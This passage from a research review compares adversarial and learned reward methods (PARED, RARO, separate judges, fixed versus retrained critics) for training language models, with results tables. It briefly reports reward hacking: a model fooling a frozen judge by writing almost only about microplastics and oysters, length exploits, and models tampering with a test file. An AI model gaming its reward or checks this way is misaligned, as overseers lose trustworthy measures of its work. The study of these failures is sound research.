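PARED's reward can also rank answers without any training, but it did much less well when used this way. Wiliński and colleagues fitted a discriminator to separate the demonstrations from answers by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, then used it to pick the best of 16 answers by that model to each new prompt. The chosen answer beat a randomly chosen one in 58.2% of decided comparisons. The rate was 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults, and the adult result was within the margin of error of no benefit.

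The same discriminator was very good at recognizing demonstrations, with an AUC of 0.875 over both audiences. The AUC fell to 0.676 in a control experiment where GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one with neutral instructions. Much of the discriminator's success therefore came from recognizing the author, which doesn't help when a single model wrote all the answers. Wiliński and colleagues add that the 16 answers were often very similar, which would limit any selection method.

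Two of the reward's eight inputs are quality scores from a separate model nine times the size of the Qwen model being trained. The demonstrations determine how to combine these scores with the other features, but the ability to recognize a helpful or harmless answer comes from the scoring model. A developer without a good scoring model would have a weaker reward, however many demonstrations were available.

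### A critic that compares answers

No short list of features can tell whether a proof or a poem is any good. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used a critic that reads the answers and reasons about them before it decides. Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), uses one language model in both roles. A training step goes as follows:

1. For each question, the model writes 16 attempts, each with its own reasoning and a final answer.
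2. With a different prompt, the same model acts as the critic. It sees the question, the expert's answer and one of the attempted answers, without the reasoning behind it, and either picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie.
3. An attempt earns 1 if the critic mistakes it for the expert's answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and, on most tasks, 0.55 for a tie. Half of its training pairs are new, and half come from a replay buffer that stores all earlier attempts.
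5. One GRPO update improves the model in both roles.

On mathematics, where the demonstrations are only final answers, the tie option makes this reward work partly like an answer key. If an attempt gives the same answer as the expert, the critic can only guess which is the expert's, so its best choice is a tie and the attempt earns 0.6. If the answers differ and the critic identifies the expert's with probability $p$ above 0.55, the attempt earns $1-p$ on average, which is less than 0.45. Matching the expert's answer therefore earns more, even if the critic is only slightly better than chance.

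Cai and colleagues tested RARO on an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), general mathematics (DeepMath) and poetry, where GPT-5 judged the model's poems against human ones. All the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family:

| | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry wins, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT with self-written explanations | 12.5% | 34.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
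| Repeated DPO | 40.4% | 33.0% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| On-policy, log-probability reward | 2.2% | 37.7% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| On-policy, exact checker | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | No checker |

RARO beat SFT by 13.7 points on Countdown, by 15.2 on mathematics with the larger model, and by 19.1 on poetry. However, SFT trained the model on answers without reasoning, so part of the gap comes from RARO's model being able to reason before answering. With a limit of 256 tokens, RARO scored 33.1% on Countdown, below SFT. The two were level at 512 tokens, and RARO's score then rose to 61.3% at 4,096 tokens while SFT's stayed the same.

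The fairest comparison for the learned reward is with the log-probability method, which also trains on the model's own reasoning but has no critic. It grades the reasoning by how likely that reasoning makes the expert's answer. This method captured some of the gain on mathematics and almost none on the other two tasks. Cai and colleagues suspect that the starting model's probabilities were too uninformative to guide it. Another likely problem is that Countdown puzzles and poetry prompts have many good answers, but the method rewards reasoning that leads to the expert's.

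### What happens when the critic changes too much or too little

Cai and colleagues report no run with a frozen critic, but their ablations on DeepMath with the 1.5-billion-parameter model show what happens when the critic fails. Without the replay buffer, the critic learned only from the latest attempts, and accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT. The model had learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks, returning to old ones as the critic forgot them. After about 300 steps the critic's reward oscillated severely, and the critic eventually labeled everything a tie.

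A critic that decided without reasoning also came to label every pair a tie. Every attempt then earned the same reward, as if there were no critic, and accuracy was 35.9%. Judging each answer alone instead of in pairs gave 36.9%, removing the tie option gave 38.6%, and using separate models for the two roles gave 39.4%.

The replay result suggests that useful refitting is cumulative. A critic has to learn to detect the model's new mistakes while still detecting the old ones. PARED does something similar by reserving half of its weight for the original data. A reward refitted this way should get closer to one that would still work if frozen.

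Tournament results give direct evidence that RARO's final critic can rank answers. Cai and colleagues had the trained 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each new DeepMath problem and then judge them in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. On Countdown, a tournament raised accuracy from 54.4% to 75.0%. These comparisons did not include the expert's answer, so the critic wasn't just checking for agreement with a reference. Some of the gain on mathematics may not depend on adversarial training, because the model fine-tuned on self-written explanations also gained about ten points under the same settings. On Countdown, though, no baseline trained without a checker gained more than three points.

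Cai and colleagues could not extract a stable set of standards from the critic, which might rank answers very differently at different points in training. On poetry, its rewards oscillated while quality improved overall. The final critic may have recovered a useful ranking, but an auditor who examined the critic halfway through training could have reached a different conclusion about what the model was learning to do.

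### A separate judge and its size

Reinforced adversarial learning, which Bou and colleagues used in the arithmetic experiment described at the start, keeps the judge separate from the model being trained. The model reasons and then answers. The judge receives the question and the final answer, with no expert answer for comparison, and outputs one token that classifies the answer as reference or generated. The reward is the probability of the "reference" token, and answers in the wrong format get zero. The judge trains on the model's new answers and the matching references, but skips updates when its recent accuracy passes a threshold, to keep it from improving much faster than the model.

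The main tests were four-digit multiplication, Countdown puzzles written as code, and converting a text description of a molecule into its chemical formula. The trained models had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters respectively, and the larger judges had 4, 32 and 32 billion:

| | Multiplication | Countdown as code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| Exact checker, no judge | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
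| Checker and same-size judge | 92.5% | 85.4% | 77.6% |
| Same-size judge alone | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| Larger judge alone | 94.9% | 87.8% | 81.6% |

The margins over SFT again depend on how much reasoning helps. SFT models had to answer immediately, which is nearly impossible for a small model multiplying four-digit numbers. Chemical formulas seem to need less explicit reasoning, and SFT beat every other method on them. Comparing the judges with the exact checker is more informative about the reward, since both methods let the model reason. The larger judges did at least as well as the checker on all three tasks, although Bou and colleagues trained the judge-only runs longer because the judge had to learn the reward first.

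On chemical formulas, even a judge of the same size did better than the checker. When all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, a checker gives no guidance, but a judge can still score some wrong answers above others. The judges did give higher scores to answers with smaller errors, and this relationship was stronger for larger judges on multiplication and the Countdown task. On multiplication, it persisted even after the judge's accuracy at telling reference answers from generated ones had fallen close to chance. We would expect this of a partly recovered reward, but Bou and colleagues didn't test whether a trained judge, once frozen, could train a model on its own.

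The frozen judge tested was Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model. The model being trained wrote abstracts for scientific papers. The real abstracts were all biomedical, but its prompt didn't say so. Haiku was told this and had to pick the real abstract from a pair containing one real and one generated. The trained model learned to fool Haiku more and more often by writing about a single subject, and by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a 14-billion-parameter judge that trained alongside the model, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety recovered after an early drop.

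This shows that a model can exploit a fixed judge, but it doesn't show that a frozen recovered reward would fail in the same way, because Haiku had not been fitted to the references. Haiku also gave only rewards of 1 or 0, unlike the other judge.

For a harder task, writing grant abstracts from a title, Bou and colleagues added a replay buffer and used a slowly updated copy of the judge to assign rewards. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell when the model found new ways to fool it, then recovered, but its accuracy on old ones stayed high. Five other language models were shown pairs of real and generated abstracts and asked to pick the generated one. They picked the real one in about 35% of cases, compared with 4% when the generated abstracts came from SFT. Human scientists made the same mistake in 55% of cases, up from 44% before training.

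### Fixed and retrained critics alongside correctness labels

The most direct comparison of a fixed and a retrained language-model critic comes from Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*. Their 7-billion-parameter model also earned rewards for correct final answers, so the experiment measures only what a critic adds to an answer key. The critic, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged the reasoning in short slices. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was as follows:

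| Reward | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 56.3% |
| With a fixed critic | 58.6% |
| With a critic retrained to recognize reference reasoning | 60.2% |
| With a critic retrained on that and on answer correctness | 61.3% |

The fixed critic provided a little under half of the total gain of 5.0 points. Liu and colleagues had trained it on another model's judgments of whether reasoning was sound, so it wasn't a frozen reward learned from demonstrations. The competition has only 30 problems, so the 2.7-point difference between the fixed critic and the best retrained one is less than the value of one problem, though the scores are averages over three training runs and many samples.

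When Damani and colleagues used their refitted discriminator as the only reward, without an answer key, the quality of stories improved slightly and accuracy on Countdown puzzles written as code hardly improved. Yet Bou and colleagues' judge, also with no answer key, reached 71.8% on a version of that task. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the judge had only 1.7 billion parameters, while the discriminator was a copy of a 3-billion-parameter model. One possible reason is that the judge received just the arithmetic expression and a note of whether the model had tampered with the test file, while the discriminator received the complete files. Another is that a tenth of Damani and colleagues' demonstrations contained cheating.

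The discriminator's input also mattered for stories, where the reward this time included a quality score from another model. A discriminator given the full text relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training, even though Damani and colleagues kept refitting the discriminator. Giving it short summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training more stable and raised the quality score. Refitting had suppressed the length exploit in PARED, but here it only made the model keep adapting to a changing reward.
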